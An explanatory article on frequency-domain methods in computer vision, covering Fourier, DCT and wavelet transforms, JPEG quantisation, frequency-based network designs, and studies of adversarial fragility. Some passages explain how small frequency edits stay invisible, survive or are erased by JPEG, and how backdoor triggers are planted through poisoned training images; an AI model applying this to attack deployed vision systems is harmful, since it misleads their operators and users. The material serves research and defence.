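# Frequency-domain learning in computer vision: camouflaged object detection, adversarial attacks and backdoors

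## What does it mean to describe an image by its frequencies?

Frequency-domain learning methods in computer vision describe an image by its coarse and fine patterns of variation instead of its individual pixels. Researchers build this description into neural networks to find objects that blend into their background. Attackers use the same description to hide changes that make a network fail. The mathematics predates both uses and comes mostly from signal processing and image compression.

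A digital greyscale image is a grid of numbers, usually whole numbers from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image is three such grids. A frequency transform turns each grid into another of the same size, in which each entry gives the strength of one pattern. An inverse transform turns these strengths back into the original pixels, apart from rounding errors.

### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. In a photograph of a picket fence, the brightness rises and falls once per slat, so the number of slats per hundred pixels gives its spatial frequency in the image. If the photographer steps back, more slats fit into a hundred pixels and the frequency goes up. Grass, knitwear and small print have high spatial frequencies, while a cloudless sky or a plain wall in lamplight has low ones. The finest pattern a pixel grid can hold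 alternates light and dark pixels, which is half a cycle per pixel.

Most objects in an image span many frequencies. A zebra's overall shape and tone lie in the low frequencies, its stripes in the middle and its hair in the high frequencies. A sharp edge needs the whole range, because the low frequencies make one side brighter than the other and the high frequencies make the step abrupt. Blurring removes the high frequencies, so a blurred edge stays where it was but goes soft. People often say "high frequency" when they mean "edges", which is a little loose because edges contain low frequencies too. A frequency band is a range of neighbouring frequencies that a method treats together.

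### The Fourier transform: amplitude and phase

The two-dimensional Fourier transform writes a whole image as a sum of striped wave patterns. For an image f with M columns and N rows it is

F(u, v) = Σ f(x, y) · exp[−2πi(ux/M + vy/N)], summed over all pixels (x, y).

The pair (u, v) specifies one wave, with u cycles across the width of the image and v cycles down its height. The wave's stripes can run at any angle, so a two-dimensional frequency has a direction as well as a fineness. The coefficient F(u, v) is a complex number, which stores two ordinary numbers. Its amplitude is the strength of the wave, and its phase gives the position of the wave's crests.

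If an image shifts a few pixels to the right, with the pixels that leave one side re-entering on the other, every amplitude stays the same and only the phases change. The amplitudes describe how much coarse and fine variation there is and in which directions it runs, while the phases describe where things are. Outlines depend on where the crests of many waves fall relative to one another, so an image rebuilt from the amplitudes of one photograph and the phases of another mostly resembles the one that supplied the phases.

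### The discrete cosine transform

Image compression mostly uses a relative of the Fourier transform, the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which needs only real numbers. JPEG, the common file format for photographs, cuts the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and applies the DCT to each block separately:

F(u, v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σ f(x, y) · cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

The sum runs over the 64 pixels of the block. The indices u and v go from 0 to 7, C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for all nonzero indices. Each index is the number of half-cycles across the block, so u = 1 is a gradual change from light to dark, and u = 7 nearly alternates between light and dark from pixel to pixel. The coefficient F(0, 0), called the DC coefficient, is eight times the average brightness of the block.

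One practical advantage of the DCT over the Fourier transform is that it avoids artificial jumps at a block's borders. The Fourier transform treats an image as if it repeated endlessly. If a block is dark on the left and light on the right, this creates a jump where one copy meets the next, and describing that jump takes high frequencies. The DCT in effect mirrors the block at its borders, so the brightness matches where the copies meet.

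A row of four pixels is short enough to transform by hand. The DCT of length four has four patterns of weights:

- (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)
- (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653)
- (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5)
- (0.271, −0.653, 0.653, −0.271)

Each coefficient is the sum of the pixel values multiplied by their weights. The row 52, 56, 64, 68 brightens gently. Its first coefficient is half the sum of its values, 240, which gives 120. Its second is 0.653·52 + 0.271·56 − 0.271·64 − 0.653·68, or about −12.62. The table compares this row with the same four values in a jagged order.

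| Pixels | Index 0 | Index 1 | Index 2 | Index 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52, 56, 64, 68 | 120 | −12.62 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 52, 68, 56, 64 | 120 | −4.59 | −4 | −11.09 |

Both rows have the same average and the same first coefficient. The last coefficient, at index 3, is close to zero for the smooth row, but for the jagged row it is the largest in magnitude after the first. Setting it to zero and transforming back therefore changes the jagged row much more. The smooth row returns as 51.8, 56.6, 63.4, 68.2, with no pixel changed by more than 0.6. The jagged row returns as 55, 60.8, 63.2, 61, with two pixels changed by more than 7.

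The squares of the four pixels add up to 14,560 in either order, and so do the squares of the four coefficients. Engineers call this sum the energy, and the rule that the transform preserves it is Parseval's theorem. It holds for any orthonormal transform, meaning one whose patterns each have length 1 and have a dot product of zero with one another. Watson (1994), in *Image Compression Using the Discrete Cosine Transform*, checks that the eight-point DCT is orthonormal by multiplying the matrix of patterns by its own transpose, which gives the identity matrix. The 8×8 formula above is orthonormal too. The Fourier formula as written is not, and it multiplies the energy by M·N, so a change of 16 to a coefficient can only be interpreted if the normalisation is known.

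### Wavelets

A Fourier coefficient depends on every pixel in the image, and changing it changes the image everywhere. A block DCT confines the effect to 64 pixels. Wavelet transforms go further and split an image into coarse and fine parts while keeping track of position. One level of the simplest of them, the Haar wavelet, works on squares of 2×2 pixels. If the top row of a square is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the four outputs are

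- LL = (a + b + c + d)/2, the coarse brightness
- HL = (a − b + c − d)/2, the change from left to right
- LH = (a + b − c − d)/2, the change from top to bottom
- HH = (a − b − c + d)/2, the diagonal change

L and H stand for low and high frequency, and the first letter here refers to the horizontal direction. Some authors put the vertical direction first, which swaps the names HL and LH.

Collecting each output over all squares gives four small images, the sub-bands, each half as wide and half as high as the original, so a 512×512 photograph becomes four 256×256 grids. LL looks like a reduced copy of the photograph, and the other three are mostly near zero, with larger values along edges and in texture. For example, a square that straddles a vertical edge, with 40 in both left pixels and 60 in both right ones, has an LL value of 100, an HL value of −20 and 0 for the other two. The energy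 is preserved here too, at 10,400 before and after. Applying the same step to the LL image gives a second level with coarser detail, and so on.

A wavelet transform is more precise about position but less precise about frequency. Its HL sub-band groups together a broad range of fine horizontal variation that the 8×8 DCT separates into several coefficients. None of the three transforms adds information to the image, but they differ in which of its properties they concentrate in a few numbers and which they spread over many.

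### Why photographs are mostly low frequency, and what JPEG does with that

Surfaces are usually much larger than a pixel, so neighbouring pixels tend to show the same surface in the same light. Two neighbouring pixels with brightnesses a and b, measured from the average, can be described by their scaled sum (a + b)/√2, which is the low frequency of the two-pixel row, and their scaled difference (a − b)/√2, which is the high frequency. If both pixels have the same variance and their correlation is ρ, the energies of the sum and difference are in the ratio 1 + ρ to 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.95, the sum holds 97.5% of the energy and the difference 2.5%.

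The effect disappears without this correlation. Watson's test input is a row of eight random numbers between −1 and 1, and the upper four of its eight DCT coefficients hold about 70% of its energy. By contrast, the example image block in *Standards-Based Codecs* has coefficients of 214, 49, 34 and −25 in the corner nearest to zero frequency, and none of the other sixty exceeds 20 in size. Those four hold about 94% of the block's energy, measured as the sum of the squared coefficients. The constant term alone holds 86%, so part of the concentration only reflects the block's average brightness, but among the other coefficients, the low-frequency ones still tend to be larger.

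People are also worse at seeing fine patterns than coarse ones. JPEG exploits both facts through quantisation, the rounding of numbers to a coarser scale. An encoder first converts the colours into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually stores the colour channels at reduced resolution. It subtracts 128 from each 8-bit value so that the numbers centre on zero, and transforms each 8×8 block. Then it divides every coefficient by a step size Q(u, v) and rounds to the nearest whole number:

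stored value = round(F(u, v) / Q(u, v)), restored value = stored value · Q(u, v).

The restored coefficient can differ from the original by up to half a step. The encoder compresses the stored numbers without further loss, and long runs of zeros take up very little space.

JPEG treats frequencies unequally by giving them different step sizes. The brightness table that Watson calls the "de facto" matrix has steps of 10 to 16 for the lowest frequencies and 99 for the highest, with a maximum of 121. For the block in *Standards-Based Codecs*, dividing by this table and rounding sets more than fifty of the 64 coefficients to zero. The example table for the colour channels in the International Telecommunication Union's text of the JPEG standard is coarser still, with 51 of its 64 steps set to 99.

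Both tables are optional examples in the ITU text, derived from experiments on what viewers could see. According to the text, halving all the steps usually makes the result nearly indistinguishable from the source. Programs with a quality slider typically scale such a table up or down. Coarse steps leave visible artefacts, which Watson points out around high-contrast edges in his reconstruction of a small picture of a space shuttle launch. To show what the highest frequencies contribute, he also transforms an 8×8 image of the letter A, sets the last row and last column of coefficients to zero, and gets back a blurred but legible A.

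### Changing one coefficient by 16

Changing one coefficient of an 8×8 block and transforming back adds a scaled copy of that coefficient's cosine pattern to the pixels, because the transform is linear. Ahumada and Watson describe rounding errors in JPEG in the same way. An error in one coefficient produces an error image in the shape of its pattern, and errors in several coefficients produce a sum of such images.

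Energy conservation gives the size. The squared change in the coefficients is 16² = 256, so the squared changes of the 64 pixels also add up to 256. That is 4 per pixel on average, and the root mean square change is 2 grey levels out of 255. The largest possible change follows from the formula. Both cosines lie between −1 and 1 and the factor in front is ¼, so no pixel can move by more than 16/4 = 4 levels. In practice the maximum is a little lower, about 3.85 when both indices are odd. For u = v = 4 every pixel moves by exactly 2, up or down. (Saving the result as whole numbers can shift each pixel by up to another half level.)

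Putting the same energy into one pixel would change that pixel by 16 levels and leave a speck that a viewer might notice on a smooth surface. The frequency edit spreads the energy over the block, which is a main reason it can be hard to see. The eye is also less sensitive to fine patterns, which helps hide high-frequency edits. Visibility still depends on the screen, the viewing distance and the picture. A faint regular pattern that vanishes in foliage may show in a clear sky. Changing four coefficients of a block by 16 each, instead of one, doubles the root mean square change to 4 levels, and the change can approach 16 at a pixel where all four patterns peak.

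The effect of quantisation on the edit depends on the frequency. Suppose the edit changes a coefficient from 0 to 16. At u = v = 7 the step is 99, and 16/99 rounds to zero, so saving the image as a JPEG with the de facto table erases the edit. At u = v = 1 the step is 12, and 16/12 rounds to 1, so the restored value is 12 and three quarters of the edit survives. Rounding can also enlarge a change. A coefficient of 40 at the highest frequency rounds to zero, but the edit raises it to 56, which rounds up to a full step of 99. This is a problem for an attacker whose images will pass through JPEG, because the frequencies that are hardest to see are also the ones that JPEG quantises most coarsely.

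### Camouflage, perturbations and backdoors

Camouflaged object detection (COD) is the task of marking the pixels of an object that closely resembles its background, such as a moth on bark or a flatfish on sand. The input is an image, and the output is a mask of the same size that gives the likelihood that each pixel belongs to the object. Researchers score the mask against one drawn by hand. Despite its name, the task is closer to segmentation than to ordinary object detection, which puts a box around each object.

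An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, computed to make a trained model err on x + δ. The attacker usually seeks the δ that most increases the model's error under a constraint ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the budget. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 of the 255 steps. The L2 norm is the square root of the energy. The one-coefficient edit above has an L2 norm of 16 grey levels and an L∞ norm below 4. An orthonormal transform preserves the L2 norm but generally not the L∞ norm, so an attacker who edits coefficients can check an L2 budget directly but has to transform back to pixels to check an L∞ budget. Both norms measure only roughly how noticeable a change is to a person.

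A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input carries a trigger. In the simplest version, the attacker adds a pattern to some of the training images and gives those images a chosen label. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker alters. The finished model performs normally on clean images, so an ordinary accuracy test does not expose the backdoor. It gives the attacker's label to images with the trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce that label. The trigger may be a visible sticker or, in frequency-domain backdoors, a change to the image's frequency coefficients. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, requires no interference with training.

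White-box and black-box describe what the attacker knows about the target model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and trained parameters, and can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the output. With black-box access, the attacker has neither. The attacker may be able to submit many images and use the outputs to find a perturbation, or may compute one on a surrogate model, a different model that the attacker has, and try it on the target. Transferability is how often a perturbation made on one model also fools another.

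## How are frequency representations built into vision models?

Designers have put frequency transforms before a vision model's first layer, inside the network, and in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A vision model is usually a stack of layers, each of which takes a grid of numbers and computes another, called a feature map, with a width, a height and a number of channels. The first layer normally receives an image with red, green and blue channels. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), a layer slides small filters, often 3×3 pixels, over the grid and adds up the products of the filter weights and the values they cover.

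### DCT coefficients as the input

A JPEG file stores DCT coefficients, which software normally turns back into pixels before a network processes the image. *Faster Neural Networks Straight from JPEG* (Gueguen, Sergeev and colleagues, 2018) stopped the decoding before the inverse DCT and trained networks on the coefficients. It adapted ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, and tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first layer of a trained CNN often contains small striped filters that resemble DCT patterns. The 8×8 DCT is also a convolution, with 64 fixed filters that move eight pixels at a time, so it could plausibly replace some early layers.

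For a 224×224 photograph, the brightness channel gives 28×28 blocks of 64 coefficients. JPEG stores colour at half the resolution here, so each colour channel has only 14×14 blocks, and the network has to combine grids of two sizes. Gueguen and colleagues tried seven designs. The most accurate enlarges the colour grids with a learned layer. It lowered the top-5 error (the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five best guesses) from 7.35% to 6.98% and raised the speed from 208 to 268 images per second. A thinner design, which adds colour only after several layers have processed the brightness, had an error of 7.43% and processed 369 images per second, 1.77 times the speed of the original.

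Some of this speed comes from moving less data, because there are half as many coefficients as pixel values. In the published reviews of *Faster Neural Networks Straight from JPEG* (2018), one reviewer estimated the thinner design's gain at about 43%, excluding decoding and data transfer. The reviewer considered this pessimistic because a pixel network also needs the inverse DCT.

The control experiments suggest that the DCT patterns are useful in their own right. Shrinking the ordinary ResNet-50 made it slightly faster but much less accurate, and switching from RGB to JPEG's colour channels without the DCT left the error at 7.36%. Gueguen and colleagues also applied a layer of 8×8 filters to the pixels. The error was slightly above the baseline when the filters were learned from a random start and lower when they were fixed DCT filters. A version of the DCT filters with overlapping blocks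 matched the best result of 6.98%, though without the speed. One practical drawback of training on JPEG coefficients is that random cropping, a standard way to vary the training images, changes which pixels share a block, so the software has to decode, crop and re-encode each image.

### Grouping and selecting the channels

In *Learning in the Frequency Domain*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) collected the coefficients with the same frequency indices (u, v) from all blocks into one channel, keeping the blocks in their original arrangement. Brightness and the two colour components contribute 64 channels each, 192 in total, so an H×W×3 image becomes an H/8×W/8×192 grid. A position in the grid gives an object's location only to within eight pixels. The finer position is still encoded, but across the block's 64 coefficients.

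To find out which channels matter, they trained a gate together with the network. The gate averages each channel over the image, passes the 192 averages through a small layer, and computes a probability that each channel is on. It then draws F(xᵢ) = 0 or 1 for channel xᵢ and multiplies the channel by the result. The loss is

L = L_acc + λ · Σ F(xᵢ), summed over the 192 channels,

where L_acc measures classification error and λ is the price of keeping a channel. A random on/off draw has no usable gradient, so they trained the gate with a smooth approximation called Gumbel softmax. At λ = 0.1, at least 80% of the channels had a probability of 3% or less of being on. The gate mostly kept low frequencies, and it kept brightness more often than colour. Xu and colleagues then replaced the gate with fixed selections, for instance 24 channels of which 14 carry brightness.

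| Input to ResNet-50 | Source image | Numbers fed in | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB pixels | 224×224 | 150,528 | 75.78% |
| All 192 DCT channels | 448×448 | 602,112 | 77.19% |
| 48 DCT channels | 448×448 | 150,528 | 77.38% |
| 24 DCT channels | 448×448 | 75,264 | 77.20% |

Dropping 168 of the 192 channels (87.5%) did not reduce accuracy, and the 24-channel network beat the pixel baseline by 1.4 points with half the input. But its coefficients come from an image with four times as many pixels as the baseline's, so the experiment mainly compares two ways of shrinking a large photograph. Halving the photograph's width and height keeps roughly the lowest 16 of 64 frequencies in each of the three colour channels, 48 in all. The 48-channel network takes the same amount of input but uses 32 channels for brightness and 8 for each of the two colour components.

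With coefficients from a 224×224 image, Gueguen and colleagues' best network reached 76.06%, only 0.28 points above the baseline. Both papers report identical baseline figures, although Gueguen and colleagues trained for 90 passes over the data and Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 210. If Xu and colleagues reused the earlier baseline, longer training may explain part of their gain.

### DCT patches in a transformer

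A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token. Its self-attention layers update every token with a weighted sum of other tokens, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. *RGB No More* (2023) points out that processing images in patches suits JPEG's 8×8 blocks.

In *Discrete Cosin TransFormer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained DCFormer, a transformer, on DCT patches. Alongside the usual position embedding, they add a frequency embedding, a set of numbers that identifies each coefficient's frequency. They argue that transformers suit this input because self-attention has a similar form to the inverse DCT, AᵀSA, which multiplies a block of coefficients S by a matrix on each side. Self-attention could therefore learn an approximate inverse, though they concede that nothing guarantees this.

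With all 64 coefficients per block, DCFormer reached 81.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as its pixel-based counterpart Swin-T, and both used 4.5 billion operations per image. Frequencies had an advantage over pixels only when the input was reduced. Keeping the 16 lowest frequencies in JPEG's zigzag order gave 79.2% with 1.3 billion operations, compared with 78.5% for a pixel image shrunk to require the same number of operations. Turning the selected coefficients back into pixels gave 79.0%, so most of this small advantage came from the selection. Averaging neighbouring coefficients, as one would average neighbouring pixels, reduced accuracy to 57.9%, because adjacent coefficients describe different patterns.

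DCFormer lost more accuracy when outlining objects. On COCO, a standard set of images of everyday scenes, the small DCFormer scored 37.9 for mask precision, which measures how well predicted outlines match the true ones. Swin-T scored 41.6, but DCFormer used less than half the computation. Li and colleagues suspect that DCFormer's smaller feature maps and the missing high-frequency texture lowered its score. Both are a concern for camouflaged object detection, which also has to trace fine boundaries.

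All these input methods transform small blocks. Networks usually classify less accurately from the Fourier transform of a whole image than from its pixels. Each coefficient of that transform depends on every pixel, so local features are hard to extract from it. *When frequency domain classification is superior to spatial* (2026) examines this gap and finds that transforming small patches can recover the accuracy. It also identifies datasets with strong global structure and few local features on which the frequency input does better.

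### Filtering the whole image in one layer

Inside a network, the main reason to use the Fourier transform is the convolution theorem:

F(x ∗ h) = F(x) · F(h)

Here ∗ is convolution, and the product on the right multiplies coefficients of the same frequency. Sliding a filter h over an image x therefore gives the same result as transforming both, multiplying the transforms, and transforming back. With the discrete transform, the convolution wraps around at the image's borders.

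For the row 52, 56, 64, 68, multiplying Fourier coefficients gives the same result as filtering the pixels directly. The filter here averages each pixel with its left neighbour. The row's Fourier coefficients are 240, −12+12i, −8 and −12−12i, and the filter's are 1, 0.5−0.5i, 0 and 0.5+0.5i. Their products are 240, 12i, 0 and −12i, and the inverse transform gives 60, 54, 60, 66. Direct averaging gives the same values if the last pixel is treated as the left neighbour of the first. The filter preserves the average brightness and removes the finest alternating pattern.

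*Global Filter Networks for Image Classification* (2021) introduces GFNet, which replaces self-attention with filtering in the frequency domain. Each filter layer takes the Fourier transform of the feature map, multiplies every coefficient by a learned weight, and transforms the result back. This is equivalent to a convolution with a filter as large as the feature map, so every output can depend on every input after one layer. Self-attention over N patches compares about N² pairs, while the fast Fourier transform takes on the order of N log N steps. Going from 14×14 to 28×28 patches multiplies N² by 16 and N log N by about 5.

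The learned weights are complex numbers, so the layer can change both amplitude and phase. But it applies the same filter to every image and at every position, whereas self-attention adapts its weights to the content. *Frequency-Informed Vision and Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey on Preprints.org that is not peer-reviewed, collects the published results. A GFNet that uses 4.5 billion operations scores 80.0% on ImageNet, and Swin-T, which uses the same number, scores 1.2 points higher. *SpectFormer* uses Fourier filters in its early layers and self-attention deeper in the network. In the survey's table, one version scores 81.7% with 6.6 billion operations, and the largest GFNet at the same image size scores 80.7% with 7.9 billion.

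Separating amplitudes from phases is also useful for varying training images. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that mix the amplitudes of several images and leave the phases unchanged. This tends to change colours, lighting and texture while mostly preserving the layout.

### Frequency channel attention

Channel attention strengthens some channels of a CNN's feature map and weakens others, and it adds little computation. The standard version averages each channel over all positions, passes the averages through two small layers, and multiplies every channel by the resulting weight between 0 and 1. *FcaNet* (2020) points out that this average is, up to a constant, the DC (zero-frequency) coefficient of the channel's DCT, so standard channel attention discards all other frequencies. FcaNet divides the channels into groups, assigns each group a different frequency pair (u, v), and replaces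 the average with the DCT coefficient at that frequency.

Suppose one channel's responses along a row are 1, 1, 0, 0 and another's are 0, 0, 1, 1. Both average 0.5, but the next DCT coefficient is about 0.92 for the first and −0.92 for the second, so it distinguishes a response on the left from one on the right. The fixed cosines add very little computation. However, each channel is still reduced to a single number, and the choice of frequencies may matter less than the idea suggests. FcaNet has three rules for selecting frequencies, and all three give a box precision of 40.3 on COCO in Zhang and colleagues' table.

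### Wavelets and aliasing

CNNs repeatedly shrink their feature maps, which saves computation but can cause aliasing, in which a fine pattern turns into a false coarse one because the remaining samples are too far apart. For example, keeping every second pixel of a row that alternates between 0 and 255 leaves only 0s or only 255s, depending on where the sampling starts. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) cites earlier findings that aliasing in downsampling and nonlinear layers makes CNNs sensitive to small shifts of the image. Zhang and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to move to the Fourier domain and remove the frequencies that the smaller grid cannot hold. This prevents aliasing in that step but also removes fine detail.

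Wavelets can shrink the token grid without discarding information. Wave-ViT, a transformer covered in Zhang and colleagues' survey, applies a wavelet transform to the keys and values, the tokens that self-attention looks up. One level turns a 56×56 grid into four 28×28 sub-bands, and stacking these as channels leaves a quarter as many positions. Self-attention then compares about 2.5 million pairs instead of 9.8 million. The small version of Wave-ViT reaches 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet with 4.3 billion operations, well above what GFNet reaches with a similar number.

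A learnable wavelet lets training adjust the transform. For two neighbouring pixels a and b, an orthonormal transform can take the form

low = a·cos θ + b·sin θ, high = a·sin θ − b·cos θ.

The Haar wavelet is the case θ = 45°. At any other angle the transform is still exactly invertible, but its high output is no longer zero on a flat surface, where a = b. Longer filters can keep both invertibility and the zero output on flat surfaces, and still leave parameters to learn. Zhang and colleagues list a deblurring network, MLWNet, that learns its wavelet.

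Unlike a Fourier layer, a wavelet layer separates fine texture from coarse layout locally, but it is still sensitive to shifts. In a row of pixels with values 40, 40, 60, 60, the edge falls between two Haar pairs, so both high-frequency outputs are zero. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the second pair becomes 40, 60 and its high-frequency output is about −14.

### Losses on coefficients

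A frequency loss leaves the model's architecture alone. During training, it transforms both the model's output and the correct image and compares their coefficients:

L = Σ w(u, v) · |F_output(u, v) − F_correct(u, v)|²

If the transform is orthonormal and all the weights w are equal, this is equivalent to the sum of squared pixel errors by Parseval's theorem, so the transform adds nothing. Any benefit must come from unequal weights or a different measure of error. The focal frequency loss, which Zhang and colleagues include among the methods for image generators, gives more weight to the coefficients that the model currently gets most wrong. In its basic form, the weight is proportional to the size of the error. If one coefficient is off by 12 and another by 3, their squared errors are in the ratio 16 to 1, and the weighting raises this to 64 to 1.

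A frequency-domain loss adds computation only during training. It is most common in models that output images, where designers use it to counter blurred detail and the regular artefacts that image generators tend to produce. A loss on the complex coefficients can detect when an image has shifted sideways and wrapped around at the edge, which a loss that compares only amplitudes would miss.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

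Recent work often uses frequency alongside pixels. *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025) argues that spectra fed directly into a network fit poorly with its spatial features. Its detector turns each frequency band back into an image-sized map, processes these maps in a second branch, and exchanges information between the two branches through attention. Several camouflaged object detectors have a similar two-branch design. Some models still use frequency data instead of pixels, such as DocPedia, a document-reading model cited in *MFH* (2025), a paper on recognising handwritten formulas.

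Aslan, Sabanci and Aslan (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Vision Transformers*, surveyed transformers with Fourier, wavelet and DCT components. They found modest, context-dependent gains in large-scale image classification and more consistent gains in image restoration and the analysis of noisy images. The open problems they list include aliasing, the loss of phase information, inefficient deployment and inconsistent evaluation. Zhang and colleagues add that most current models struggle to separate the bands accurately and to combine the strengths of high and low frequencies. Their survey is useful as a catalogue, but it wrongly describes the real part of a Fourier coefficient as its amplitude and the imaginary part as its phase. The amplitude is the square root of the sum of the squares of both parts, and the phase is an angle.

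Published ImageNet accuracies for the plain ResNet-50 vary enough to change whether FcaNet appears to improve on it. Zhang and colleagues list FcaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone at 78.4%. Xu and colleagues list the plain ResNet-50 at 75.8%, which would mean frequency channel attention adds 2.6 points. Li and colleagues list the plain network at 79.3%, presumably with a newer training recipe and with slightly larger images, which would make FcaNet 0.9 points worse.

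## Which frequencies do trained networks rely on, and does that explain their fragility?

Many researchers have attributed the success of adversarial perturbations to image detail that people cannot see. On this account, networks learn to use fine patterns that correlate with the labels, so an attacker who alters these patterns can change the network's answer without visibly changing the picture. There is good evidence that networks use high frequencies, but much weaker evidence that this makes them fragile.

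### Predictions that follow the high frequencies

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, argued for this account mainly with experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. They split each image's Fourier coefficients at a radius r from zero frequency, then applied the inverse transform to the inner coefficients to get a low-frequency image and to the outer ones to get a high-frequency image. With r = 12, the low-frequency image looks almost identical to the original, and the high-frequency image is barely visible. They showed eight test images for which ResNet-18, a small CNN, classified the original and the high-frequency image correctly but the low-frequency image wrongly.

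Such images create a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose a person gives an image x and its low-frequency part x_l the same label, but the network gives them different labels. The network is then wrong about at least one of them. If the attack budget exceeds the distance between x and x_l, an attacker can replace x with x_l, so the network cannot be both accurate and robust at x. This argument is valid, but its condition on the budget is hard to meet, because removing the high frequencies can change pixels beside a sharp edge by far more than the 8 levels of a typical L∞ budget.

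Wang and colleagues selected the eight images, and their average results look different from those examples. A network trained only on the low-frequency parts of images (r = 12) classified 75.2% of the unfiltered test images correctly, while one trained only on the high-frequency parts scored 10.0%, which is chance. An object detector tested on COCO had a precision of 35.6 on the original images, 27.5 on their low-frequency parts and 10.7 on their high-frequency parts.

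The 10.0% probably understates the information in the high frequencies, because that network was not trained on the low frequencies that dominate an ordinary photograph. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, filtered both the training and the test images. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, their models exceeded 50% accuracy on high-frequency images that look nearly blank without added contrast, and 30% on low-frequency images that look like blobs of colour.

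Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the network's dependence on fine detail by smoothing the first layer's filters, adding the neighbouring weights to each weight. They then tested the network with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack that repeatedly takes small steps to increase the error while staying within the budget. At a budget of about 8/255, the strongest smoothing raised accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images, reached 40.3% under attack and 70.7% on clean images. Smoothing one layer does not remove the high frequencies entirely, but the gain would probably have been larger if they were the main cause of the fragility.

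### Fourier sensitivity maps

Yin and colleagues measured sensitivity one frequency at a time and plotted the results as a Fourier heat map. For each frequency (i, j), they made a striped pattern U(i, j) with an L2 norm of 1, whose only nonzero Fourier coefficients are at that frequency and its mirror image. They added it to test images with a random sign:

X′ = X + r · v · U(i, j), with r = +1 or −1.

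The map shows the error rate at position (i, j), with the low frequencies in the centre. The strength v was 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A norm of 4 over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 colour channel is a root mean square change of about 32 grey levels out of 255. For a 224×224 ImageNet photograph, the change is about 18 levels. These stripes are easy to see, so the maps do not directly show which frequencies would cause errors if the change were only a few levels.

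A normally trained network was highly sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and adding Gaussian noise to the training images both greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. The same trade-off appears with everyday image damage. Random noise has a larger share of high frequencies than photographs do, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low ones. The table gives Yin and colleagues' accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over five levels of severity for the damaged images.

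| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Fog | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 68% | 54% | 90% | 82% |
| With Gaussian noise | 94% | 92% | 83% | 72% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 83% | 69% | 73% | 77% |
| AutoAugment | 97% | 78% | 86% | 95% | 95% |

AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image transformations during training, improved robustness to all four kinds of damage in the table. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes, so the improvement did not come simply from training on the kinds of damage used in the test.

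Frequency did not predict every outcome. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise whose typical strength at each frequency matched that of fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency stripes, but its accuracy on images with the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. The noise matches fog's amplitudes but not its spatial structure, which may be why the training did not improve accuracy on fog.

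Yin and colleagues also averaged the spectra of successful PGD perturbations. For the ordinary network, the perturbations' energy was spread roughly evenly over all frequencies, so they were "high-frequency" only in comparison with photographs. For the adversarially trained network, the energy was mostly at low frequencies. Because the ordinary network was fragile almost everywhere on the map, they expected that an attacker restricted to low frequencies would also find errors easily.

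The way researchers plot a spectrum can also exaggerate its high frequencies. A two-dimensional grid contains many more fine waves than coarse ones, so a flat spectrum has about 80% of its energy above half the highest horizontal frequency. A flat spectrum therefore rises towards the high end if the graph sums the energy in rings around zero frequency, but stays level if the graph averages within each ring.

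### Spectral bias

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn low-frequency functions first. Frequency here describes the function from input to output, and it is high if the output swings back and forth as the input changes slightly. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) calls this response frequency, to distinguish it from image frequency. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that networks fit a function's slow variations before its fast ones, and that the slow ones better survive random changes to the parameters. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves the bias for very large networks, in which each component of the function has its own learning speed. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) finds it in image classifiers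 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

A network with this bias can still depend on fine image detail. For example, suppose a network's output is three times the coefficient of an image's finest pattern. This is a straight-line function, as smooth as a function can be, but it depends only on the highest image frequency. In practice, networks seem to learn low image frequencies early. After one pass through the training data, Wang and colleagues' network classified about 40% of the training images correctly from their lowest frequencies (r = 4). They suspect this is because the labels came from people, who mostly judge by coarse structure.

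### Dependence on the dataset

Much of the early evidence that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency came from CIFAR-10. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) also tested ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version with smaller images. They calculated how strongly a network's output responds to each part of a PGD perturbation and took the DCT of the result. For ordinarily trained networks, the response lay towards high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and in the low to middle range on the other two datasets.

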